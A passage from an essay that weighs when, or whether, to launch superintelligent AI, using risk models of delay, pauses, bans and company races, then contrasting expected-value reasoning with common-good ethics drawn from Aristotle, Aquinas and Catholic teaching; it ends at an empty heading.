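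The aim of people who care only about reducing suffering can conflict with preventing extinction, much as caution did for Pettigrew's utilitarian. A launch that killed everyone painlessly would prevent all future human suffering. Sotala and Gloor suggest avoiding the conflict where possible, by seeking measures that reduce the risk of either vast suffering or extinction without increasing the risk of the other. A ban on AI systems that can feel pain might be one, if anyone could enforce it.

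## Would refusing to build it leave the world safer?

A ban on superintelligence would remove the risk of launching it, but people would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misuse of the AI that already exists. Whether refusing makes the world safer depends on how those risks compare with the risk of a launch, and on whether everyone else would refuse.

### Risks that build up and risks taken once

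A background extinction risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. This is a state risk, which people face for as long as they remain in a vulnerable state. Launching a superintelligent AI carries a transition risk, which people take once and can reduce by preparing well. Delaying the launch adds to the total state risk but lowers the transition risk if safety research is working.

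Damon Binder published a very simple model of this trade-off in 2021, which Bostrom cites among the forerunners of his own. Binder's model concerns humanity's survival, not the lifespans of people now alive. Suppose that humanity faces a yearly extinction risk of *b* without superintelligence, that a successful launch removes this risk for good, and that a launch after *t* years would fail with probability *p*. The chance that humanity lasts until the launch and then survives it is

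e^(−bt) × (1 − p).

Each year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion *b*, while research increases the second, the chance of a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly proportional growth in that chance falls to *b*.

Suppose that *b* is 0.1% and that research removes a tenth of the launch risk each year. If the launch risk is 50%, a year of research raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a proportional gain of 10%, which is a hundred times the loss from background risk. If the launch risk is only 0.5%, the chance of success rises from 99.5% to 99.55%. That gain of 0.05% is half the loss from background risk, so waiting makes success less likely overall.

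If safety improves at a steady rate, *r*, the two effects balance when p = b/(b + r). In the table, launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Yearly extinction risk without superintelligence | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years |

Bostrom's formula for the best delay has nearly the same form. It allowed a launch at 19% because it used a person's yearly risk of dying (2.5%), which is far higher than most estimates of humanity's yearly risk of extinction.

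Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it feared a nuclear attack and put its own yearly risk at 1%, it would launch a superintelligent AI once the risk of doing so fell to 9%, even if everyone else would be safer waiting until that risk was below 1%. He worries that publishing a safety technique could do harm, because one that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8% might prompt this government to launch at once. But without the technique, the government would still have launched a few years later, when the risk reached 9%. The technique would therefore add to the danger only if somebody more patient would otherwise have launched first or persuaded the government to wait.

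The model also assumes that a successful launch ends all other dangers. If a launch only halved the background risk, the limit in the middle row would fall from 0.9% to about 0.5%. If it left the background risk unchanged, as it might if superintelligence spread Nielsen's recipes for ruin, safety would be no reason to launch.

### Getting through the dangerous period faster

Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, also provides an argument for faster growth, which he later developed with Trammell. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. It is low in a farming society, high once people can engineer pandemics, and low again when they are rich enough to pay for good protection. Faster growth gets people through the middle stage sooner. As Bostrom summarises the conclusion, faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances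 even if it raises near-term risk.

If the dangerous stage lasts 50 years at a risk of 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 39%. If growth is twice as fast and the stage lasts 25 years, the chance falls to 22%.

The result holds only if the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology rather than from inventing things. If each dangerous invention carries its own risk when it first appears, faster growth packs the same risks into fewer years. The yearly risk then doubles to 2%, and the chance of catastrophe over 25 years is again 39%. If faster growth also leaves less time for testing and the yearly risk triples to 3%, the chance rises to 53%, so faster growth makes the world more dangerous. The result also depends on the dangerous stage ending, which happens only if people spend their new wealth on protection and that protection works.

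Launching a superintelligence is a transition risk, so launching sooner doesn't reduce the risk. The argument therefore supports faster growth in general better than it supports an early launch. It would support an early launch if superintelligence were the only way out of the dangerous stage, but less capable AI might provide the same wealth and protection.

### A ban that never ends

If the background risk in Binder's model never falls, humanity is certain to die out eventually without a launch, so even a launch with a 99% risk would be better than a permanent ban. If only superintelligence could realise most of humanity's potential, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

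The claim about extinction depends on the background risk staying constant. If that risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every 50 years, the chance that humanity would ever die out would be only about 7%. Never launching would then be safer than any launch with a higher risk. People alive today would still lose a great deal under a permanent ban if they could have had the extra centuries of life that Bostrom expects.

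Few people are asking for a permanent ban, but a temporary one might never end. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water, and would balk again a minute later. Endless delay could happen even if nobody was inconsistent. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, waiting a few decades will suit them, and by then a new group with the same reasons to wait will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this if there were many developers. The danger is greater if one international body controls the timing, so an effective ban is also more likely to last too long.

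A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Leave background risk aside, and suppose that a launch today has a 20% risk, that a ban lasting some decades would cut the risk to 2%, and that the ban has a probability *c* of becoming permanent. If a future without superintelligence counts for nothing, the ban is better as long as

(1 − c) × 0.98 > 0.8,

which means that *c* must be below about 18%. If a future without superintelligence would be half as good as one with it, *c* can be as high as 37%. Later generations can also repeal a ban that has lasted too long, and nobody can reverse extinction.

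### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm in 14 ways, the last of which is that the pause could become permanent. Several concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. If people ignore calls for a pause and no disaster follows, they may take the campaigners' later warnings less seriously.

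Refusal could also push the work underground or to countries with fewer scruples. An exemption for national security could shift it from companies to the armed forces, with less public oversight, more effort spent on weapons and a higher risk that somebody uses AI to stage a coup. Under an international agreement, some signatories might cheat and others might accuse them of it, perhaps to the point of conflict.

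A pause could also make the eventual launch more abrupt. If companies stop training large models but chips and algorithms keep improving, the first models after the pause could be far more capable than the last ones before it, and people would have had no intermediate systems to get used to. In an extreme case, the pause would last until anyone could build a dangerous model on a home computer, and no government could control that.

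Bostrom doesn't assign probabilities to these outcomes, so they don't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of them, including militarisation and conflict between states, are also risks without a pause. He grants that a failed campaign could help by winning more money for safety research or prompting governments to prepare.

The risks differ with the kind of pause. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement agency, and it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would bring more bureaucracy and a greater risk of military exemptions. An international prohibition with good inspections could also prevent military programmes, but it is the most likely of the three to become permanent, and Bostrom fears that the body enforcing it could grow into a global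 tyranny. He also suggests a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

### The case for a global halt

Yudkowsky and Soares favour the international prohibition. They argue that nobody knows how to give an AI any particular goal, so a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp." Governments that see it as a prize have a reason to get it first, but they would lose that reason if they came to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares. They also wouldn't need to agree with each other on moral values, or on whether humanity should ever build superintelligence, to ban it now.

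Some governments might not be convinced, so *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* calls for monitoring and strict enforcement, even against states that refuse to take part. It treats the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. Yudkowsky and Soares also advise against a milder plan in which countries would only prepare to shut down AI research later. They explain in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they aren't confident the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

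A halt may be easier to enforce than it sounds, because advanced AI depends on specialised chips. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, these chips are typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than ordinary processors, and they come from a complex supply chain with few key suppliers. Inspectors could watch those suppliers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit large training runs and some kinds of research, verify compliance, and leave current safe uses of AI alone. Like the 2025 statement, the agreement would permit superintelligence once people could build it safely. The researchers admit that the political will for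 it doesn't exist yet.

The risk of a launch determines how strong this case is when weighed against Bostrom's list of dangers. In the earlier calculation, if that risk is 95%, even a ban with a 90% chance of becoming permanent is better than launching. If the risk is 10%, a ban with more than about an 8% chance of becoming permanent is worse than launching. A government that threatened war to stop a rival's data centre would also need to be very confident about the danger, especially if the rival had nuclear weapons.

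Daniel Kokotajlo and five colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose a middle course between racing to build superintelligence and halting work on it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), their plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan against the charge that enforcing it would require a police state. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. The chips in those data centres would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China stop their work at any time.

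Those rules would apply to a few large businesses, and ordinary people would hardly notice them. But this defence gets weaker the longer a delay lasts. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 today would need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to search many more buildings, or governments would have to restrict research into algorithms. Such research is harder to detect, and restricting it is closer to censorship. Governments could enforce a delay of 10 or 15 years with much less intrusion than an indefinite ban.

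### Someone else will build it anyway

A company that considers superintelligence dangerous may still decide to build it because it expects less careful rivals to do so otherwise. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its rivals will succeed, and a 20% risk of catastrophe if they do. If the company stays out, the overall risk is

0.9 × 20% = 18%.

If the company takes part, superintelligence is certain to arrive, but the company's influence lowers the risk to 15%, so taking part makes the world safer. Now suppose that another competitor makes everyone hurry and the risk rises to 19%. The world would then be safer if the company stayed out, even though it is as careful as before.

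Suppose the company has an even chance of winning, and its own system would carry a 10% risk while a rival's would carry 20%. The average risk is 15%. If the extra competition raises these risks to 13% and 25%, the average is 19%. Either average could easily arise, so to justify taking part, the company has to know how its rivals will react as well as how careful it is itself.

It also needs to be right that its rivals will build. If the chance of that were 50% instead of 90%, staying out would leave a risk of only 10%, and even the more favourable version of taking part would add to the danger. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with similar numbers, reasoning that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds superintelligence and 60% when somebody else does. That is correct if somebody else is certain to build it, but stopping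 is the better bet if the chance that they do is below 50%.

The belief that rivals will build superintelligent AI can also be self-fulfilling. Each company expects the others to go ahead partly because they expect the same of it, so all of them may build something that each would rather nobody built. Each can also believe that it is the most careful, though at most one of them can be right. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. For people in their position, the argument that someone else will build superintelligent AI is at least as much a reason to seek an agreement as a reason to build it.

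Dario Amodei thinks a careful company can also change how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, because builders can change it. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety methods and compete for staff who care about safety. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He admits this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own account of how a few practices spread, which doesn't show whether Anthropic has lowered the risk by more than its success has raised it.

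### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman that Rendall and colleagues cite, explains why even a careful leader may cut corners on safety. In the model, two teams know how far apart they are. Each chooses a safety level *s*, the probability that its system won't cause a disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, but the leader can choose a level up to Δ higher than its rival's and still finish first. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by the other team at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

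If the leader chooses *s*, its rival can win only by going below s − Δ. The rival prefers that gamble to letting the leader win if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s.

The leader can therefore stay in front only if its level of safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. Suppose that Δ is 0.2. If each team thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader can have at most a 20% chance of a safe outcome and stay in front. If each thinks the other's victory would be half as good as its own (*e* = 0.5), the limit is 40%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still stay in front. A longer lead or less hostility lets the leader be safer. A less obvious result is that teams in the model tend to take more risk when they know how capable their competitors are.

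The numbers are artificial, but actual leads are short. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Enmity could also be high. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials who dread falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

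Having more developers also makes it more likely that someone will misjudge the danger. If ten developers each independently have a 5% chance of mistaking a deadly system for a safe one, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The least cautious developer then decides the outcome for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

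The triple risk that Rendall and colleagues describe also includes war. Rival powers can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each might believe it would win a war. A country that saw its rival's AI improving itself rapidly might attack before it was too late. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a source of tension. Rendall and colleagues also say war might not follow, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extremely dangerous. But these reasons are weaker once the technology is visibly close.

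Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that the United States should race to build a healthy lead so that it could use part of that lead to improve safety. In the model just described, a longer lead does allow more caution. But it makes the world safer only if the leader chooses to use it that way, and Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would share human goals. They add that China might respond as America pulled ahead, and that a monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

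Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a race to superintelligence. If he is right, then when an American company assumes a 90% chance that someone else will build it, most of that chance may come from other Americans, whom American law could restrain. But China's public behaviour is limited evidence of its plans, and China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States already was. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if arms control fails, because it would help whoever launches first.

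### What the companies have done

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January (also reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making AI more capable. Amodei would like the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, so that AI doesn't start designing its own successors faster than people can follow.

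Two groups have estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates, which are medians with wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock (2026) give theirs in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | What it postpones | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
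| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The waiting-period estimates assume that developers keep to the rule while AI speeds up research. The pretraining delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. A waiting period has a limited effect for a similar reason. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their analysis uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement between the two groups is not independent confirmation.

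Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain an extra year or two. If the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a two-year delay would bring it down to about 16%, a 126-day delay to 19.3%, and a three-day delay to 19.98%. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström says Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop.

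These calculations measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Six weeks of security work could matter much more than three days of extra time if it stopped a thief from copying the model. Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the work achieves that. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Amodei says the company has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee, and they may be able to find out.

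Dave Karpf objects to leaving the decision to companies. He notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, but their responses don't bind them. Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally.

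Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed people could build AI safely. Lifland favours an immediate pause, which he thinks would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. Under his plan, the United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would lose some of its lead during the pause, but it would find out whether China would go ahead anyway, as Amodei assumes.

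## How does reasoning about the common good differ from adding up benefits?

Companies that build AI because a rival might be less careful usually argue the same way as campaigners who want to stop them. Both estimate what would happen under each option and how likely it is, then recommend the option with the best total. People who reason from the common good start with what members of a community owe each other. They also care about outcomes, but they rule out some options no matter how good the total looks.

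### From Aristotle to the Second Vatican Council

In the *Politics*, Aristotle classified governments by whose interest the rulers pursue. True governments pursue the common interest. Tyranny serves only the tyrant, oligarchy only the rich, and democracy only the poor, so he considered all three corrupt. By this standard, a gain for the majority is not the common good, however large the majority. He compared a good ruler to a ship's helmsman, who looks after everyone aboard and benefits only because he is aboard himself.

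Aristotle also denied that a state is merely an agreement to trade and keep the peace. If Corinth and Megara stood so close that their walls touched, and their citizens could intermarry, they would still be two cities, because the citizens would not share a life. He thought a state exists so that people can live well together, and that good is not a sum of benefits each person could have separately. But he had a narrow idea of who belonged. Labourers could not be citizens of his best state, and slaves worked its land.

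In the thirteenth century, Aquinas made the common good central to his account of justice. He wrote that it differs from an individual's good not only in how many people benefit, but also as a whole differs from a part. On this view, adding up private gains does not produce a common good, however many people receive them.

The Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et spes* (1965) gives the definition that Catholics use today. It calls the common good "the sum of those conditions of social life" that give groups and individuals fairly full and easy access to their own fulfilment. The word "sum" is misleading, because it refers to conditions, not benefits. The document's examples of what everyone needs include food, shelter, education, work and freedom of conscience. One person's abundance of these doesn't make up for another's lack.

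The bishops also argued that the common good now involves duties to the whole human race, because people in different countries depend on each other more and more. Alongside the common good, they affirmed individual rights that they called universal and inviolable. They already warned of human extinction, writing that "the magnified power of humanity threatens to destroy the race itself."

### An account without theology

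People who aren't Catholic, or religious at all, can reason this way too. In *Working for the Common Good*, Thakkar (2022) takes up a question from the socialist tradition, whether citizens have a duty to work for the common good. He distinguishes a duty to serve it as well as possible from a duty to make a genuine contribution, and only the first resembles a consequentialist's duty to maximise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Common Good*, Waheed Hussain and Margaret Kohn (2024) find versions of the idea in Locke, Rousseau, Hegel, Rawls and others.

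Hussain and Kohn define the common good as certain interests that members of a community share and have a duty to care for, together with the facilities they provide for everyone because of that duty. Typical examples are roads, courts, schools, clean air and freedom of speech. The duty comes from the members' relationship, as a family's duty to look after its home does. A utilitarian instead derives duties from welfare, and thinks that parents should feed their children only when doing so produces the most welfare. Even a prioritarian might have to harm their own child if that did slightly more good for the worst-off person in the world.

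Unlike adding up benefits, reasoning about the common good also considers people's motives. Hussain and Kohn imagine a society in which high salaries and close supervision make judges and legislators do their jobs well, though none of them cares about anyone outside their own circle. Philosophers in this tradition think something is missing, as it would be if parents fed their children only to avoid a fine. This objection is more convincing for families than for strangers, and most people would probably accept a fair judge who only wanted the salary. But officials who care only about their pay may not do the right thing when it would end their careers.

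A society run by a kind and competent superintelligence is a harder test, because it might never break down. What it would lack depends on which interests its members share. In Aristotle's version, they share an interest in a joint activity, which Hussain and Kohn compare to a play whose parts only a group can perform. A machine that governed perfectly would take one of the best parts, governing, away from people. In the liberal version, people mainly share an interest in being free to run their own lives, and a machine could protect much of that freedom. But Rawls counted the freedom to vote and hold office as part of the common good, and those freedoms mean little if a machine makes every important decision.

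### Leo's encyclical

The fullest recent statement of the Catholic view is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) that Pope Leo XIV published in May 2026. In paragraphs 59 to 64, Leo distinguishes the common good from the sum of individual benefits. Suppose a superintelligence invents a treatment that gives a tenth of humanity 600 extra years of life and everyone else nothing. The total gain is the same as if everyone gained 60 years. Someone who adds up life years has no reason to prefer either result, but only the equal gain is a good that everyone shares.

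Leo sets out companion principles in paragraphs 65 to 73. One is the universal destination of goods, the principle that the world's goods are meant for everyone. It allows private property, but owners may not use their property in a way that keeps others from getting what they need. The inventors of the treatment in the example would violate this principle if they could supply everyone but sold it only to the rich.

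Subsidiarity means that larger institutions should leave decisions to smaller ones, closer to the people affected, when the smaller ones can manage, and should help them to do so. Believers disagree about what this requires. A blog called The Libertarian Catholic quotes Leo's paragraphs on subsidiarity and concludes that Catholic social teaching is "profoundly anti-statist in its structural logic." Yet in one of those paragraphs, Leo wants individuals and families to act freely "as far as possible, without harming the common good." Families and towns can't protect themselves from a superintelligence that someone launches on another continent, so that kind of danger clearly calls for action by a larger body. Subsidiarity also counts against a company deciding alone, because the decision affects everyone on Earth.

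Solidarity is a commitment to the good of everyone and of each person. Hussain and Kohn describe it as treating another person's basic interests much as you treat your own. For example, if a friend has nowhere to sleep, you offer your couch. Hussain thought solidarity allows people to compete but limits how much they can lose, and he contrasted a "friendly competition" with a "life or death struggle." Solidarity doesn't automatically favour caution, because it also applies to the sick. Someone who cares about a stranger's cancer as they would about their own has a strong reason to want a cure soon.

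### The same gamble without a total

In the earlier gamble, launching carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, but if all goes well, people get 60 more years of life instead of 40. If a company launches without asking anyone, the expected total is still higher than if it doesn't launch.

A common-good reasoner would ask who has imposed the danger on whom. The developers are not quite tyrants in Aristotle's sense, since they would die with everyone else. Like his helmsman, they share the risks of the voyage. But a helmsman steers for people who chose to board the ship, and the other eight billion people never agreed to take this risk.

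Another difference is that reasoning about the common good counts the community itself among the things the gamble puts at risk. Jones's planner was indifferent between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a tenth of humanity. To someone who cares about the community, the chance of extinction is plainly worse, because if a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could look after the bereaved, punish whoever was responsible and change the rules.

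People also have conflicting interests in the gamble, and theorists of the common good disagree about how to treat these conflicts. In an earlier example, the best launch date was today for an 80-year-old and about 15 years away for a child. Under what Hussain and Kohn call a communal conception, both should set their private interests aside, as a family whose house is on fire tries to save the house rather than each person's own room. They would then ask what serves their common interests, such as staying alive together.

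A distributive conception applies a principle of fairness to people's competing interests. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the least advantaged. If the least advantaged are the sick and the poor, who have the least to lose from a failed launch, the principle might favour launching early. But Rawls preferred the communal approach wherever common interests could settle a question. They may not settle this one, because nearly everyone also shares an interest in avoiding death from old age.

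### Sacrificing some people for others

In paragraph 117 of his encyclical, Leo rejects sacrificing some people for the benefit of others. The tradition has not always protected individuals so firmly. Aquinas thought it praiseworthy to kill a dangerous sinner to protect the community, just as a surgeon amputates a diseased limb to save the body. If people are only parts of a whole, it is hard to see why they should not be sacrificed whenever the whole would benefit.

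Aquinas did set a limit in *Whether it is lawful to kill the innocent?*, where he answered that it never is. He argued from the common good itself, saying that the righteous are the chief part of the community and their lives preserve it. This is a weak basis for the limit, since it seems to protect people because of what they contribute. The Church now relies more on rights. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, published by the American bishops' conference (USCCB), requires public authorities to respect each person's fundamental rights when they act for the common good. The Church has also rejected the death penalty since 2018.

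A ban on intentional killing doesn't obviously cover launching a superintelligent AI, because the launch isn't an attempt to kill anyone. But Weiss (2017) reads Aquinas as also forbidding actions that foreseeably cause the deaths of innocent people, whether or not anyone intends those deaths and no matter how great the good that results. Developers who put the risk of such deaths at 10% can't call them unforeseeable.

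But taken literally, this rule would forbid many things, including road building. Roads come first in Hussain and Kohn's list of common goods, yet road accidents foreseeably kill more than a million people a year. Roads do differ from a launch, because people can vote on speed limits, drive more carefully or stay at home, and a crash doesn't end the community. These differences make a good case against the launch, but that case depends on who has a say and how much people could lose, not on whether the deaths are foreseeable. As Weiss reads him, Aquinas also bases his rule on God's authority over life and death, which many people don't accept.

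If superintelligence would really have cured people, refusing to launch it would have victims too. The political philosopher Michael Walzer treats the injuries of soldiers wounded defending a country as a burden for the whole community, which should pay for their care. He extends this to miners, whose dangerous work benefits everyone, and would have the public pay for mine safety research and decent pensions. If a community gave up superintelligence for everyone's safety, the old and the sick would bear most of the harm. By Walzer's reasoning, the rest would owe them a serious effort to find cures by other means. A utilitarian would fund the same research only if it were the best use of the money.

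### Ageing and other limits

Leo criticises transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, and posthumanism, which in this debate means looking forward to beings that are no longer human. The encyclical is furthest from Bostrom's case for ending ageing in its discussion of human limits, including ageing, in paragraphs 118 to 120.

People can respect human limits without opposing technology. The Second Vatican Council called humanity's achievements a sign of God's grace and said that people's responsibilities grow with their power. It also said that a person matters more for what they are than for what they have, and that technical advances can supply the material for human progress but can't bring it about alone. Someone who agrees can welcome a longer life without thinking that a short one is a failure. They may also worry that people who see frailty as a defect will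 start to see frail people as defective. Communities depend heavily on people caring for those who can't yet, or can no longer, care for themselves.

These arguments show that a life with limits can be good, but not that any particular limit is worth keeping. Vaccines and glasses overcome human limits too, and the Church runs thousands of hospitals. Grief over children's deaths brought families together, but nobody thinks this made it a mistake to reduce child mortality. If a safe treatment for ageing existed, solidarity with the old would be a reason to offer it to them.

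A community of people who hardly aged might still have trouble renewing itself. Aristotle thought that equal citizens should take turns in office, and complained that the politicians of his day clung to power as if it were medicine keeping them alive. If rulers and owners lived for 1,400 years, the young might wait centuries for their turn. Governments designed term limits and inheritance taxes for people with ordinary lifespans, and would have to redesign them. That is a reason to introduce a treatment for aging carefully, but not to let people die without it.

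### Having a say

The Second Vatican Council held that taking part in public life is valuable in itself. The bishops praised countries that let as many citizens as possible share in public affairs "with genuine freedom." Participation may also lead to better decisions. Aristotle suggested that a crowd of ordinary people can judge better than a few experts, just as a feast many people contribute to can be better than one paid for by a single person. He added that experts aren't always the best judges of their own work, since the person who lives in a house knows more about its faults than the builder does.

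The last comparison supports giving the public a say over AI systems they already use. It gives less support for a public say before a launch, because nobody has lived under a superintelligence, and a fatal one would leave nobody to judge it. Aristotle also raised the opposing argument that only physicians can judge physicians, and he doubted that every crowd is wise. His compromise was to let the people choose officials and hold them to account, but not serve individually in the highest offices. Applied to a launch, this would mean that engineers estimate the danger and the public decides, through representatives it can dismiss, whether to accept it.

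Participation is a weaker requirement than consent. If every person on Earth had to agree, one refusal would stop any launch, and one refusal could also block a treaty against it. The philosopher Joshua Cohen proposes a standard that a large society can meet, in which citizens give each other reasons that they could expect others to accept as equals. "It will make our shareholders rich" fails this test. "It may cure your mother" and "it may kill your children" both pass, so the test improves the debate without deciding it.

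### People not yet born

A total utilitarian's duty to the future grows with the number of people who might live in it. Someone who thinks of humanity as a continuing community instead has a duty to hand on a world in which its next members can live well. The conservative writer Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. The Second Vatican Council said the future depends on people who can give later generations "reasons for living and hoping."

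On the common-good view, it makes little difference whether the future could hold 10^14 people or 10^45. Nobody has a duty to fill the galaxy, and the living need not give up everything for the sake of enormous numbers of future people. Ending the community would still be a grave wrong, even if most living people gained from the gamble, because each generation received its institutions from earlier ones and holds them partly for later ones.

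Reasoning about the common good also avoids a puzzle for the person-affecting view, which implies that people born under a permanent tyranny have no complaint about the AI launch if they wouldn't have existed without it. The head of a school ought to keep the roof in repair for next year's pupils, whoever they turn out to be. The duty is to the people who will fill a place in the community, even if a different decision would have put different people there.

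Common-good reasoning also gives a direct answer to Barnett's claim that an AI civilisation might be as valuable as ours. A family would refuse to be replaced by happier strangers, and it wouldn't have to prove that its own members were happier to justify refusing. But this answer is harder to defend if people create, and share their lives with, digital minds that can suffer. Aristotle's citizens were sure that slaves had no claim to membership of the community. Modern defenders of the common good would have to either accept conscious machines as members or explain why they should be excluded.

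### Could a utilitarian agree with all this?

Trust, participation and solidarity have good effects, so a utilitarian can count them as benefits. Hussain and Kohn give the example of John Stuart Mill, who wanted citizens to take an active interest in public affairs because he thought political arrangements that encourage this do the most good overall. A utilitarian could also support a firm rule against gambling with other people's lives, since developers who make exceptions will often misjudge the odds in their own favour.

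If trust counts as one benefit among others, a larger benefit can still outweigh it. In the gamble above, a launch without consent remains better on expected value unless the resulting loss of trust is as bad for each survivor as losing about 15 and a half of their 60 years. The loss might be that bad, but if success brought 1,400 years of life, it would have to cancel more than 1,350 of them. No plausible estimate of the value of being consulted is that high. A utilitarian who relies on Mill's argument therefore has to accept that a large enough benefit justifies ignoring everyone's wishes. Relying on a firm rule instead would bring the utilitarian closer to defenders of the common good, but only while following the rule does more good than breaking it.

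### Disagreement about what flourishing is

Hussain and Kohn report that the idea of a common good has become less prominent because many scholars doubt that a modern society can agree on one. Even Aquinas's followers disagree about what it is. Goyette (2013) criticises the legal philosopher John Finnis and other new natural law theorists for treating the political common good as limited and as a means to the private good of individuals and families. Goyette thinks the common good is higher than any private good and consists in the virtuous life of the whole people. A government that adopted his account would have to decide which lives are virtuous, and people who disagreed with its decisions might fear the government more than superintelligent AI.

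One reply is that a community doesn't need a finished definition. Some theorists treat the common good as something people work out by arguing about it, and the philosopher Michael Sandel thinks citizens can improve their preferences by deliberating together. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain tied the common good to pluralism and the rights of minorities, whose ideas others might overlook. This makes the idea safer, but people can't get a definite answer from it until they have had the argument.

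The disagreement also weakens some conclusions more than others. Monks, athletes and stockbrokers have different ideas of a good life, but none of them can live it if they are dead or if a machine controls everything they do. An argument against risking extinction or permanent subjection therefore needs little agreement about flourishing, far less than an argument that people should accept ageing.

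### No rate of exchange

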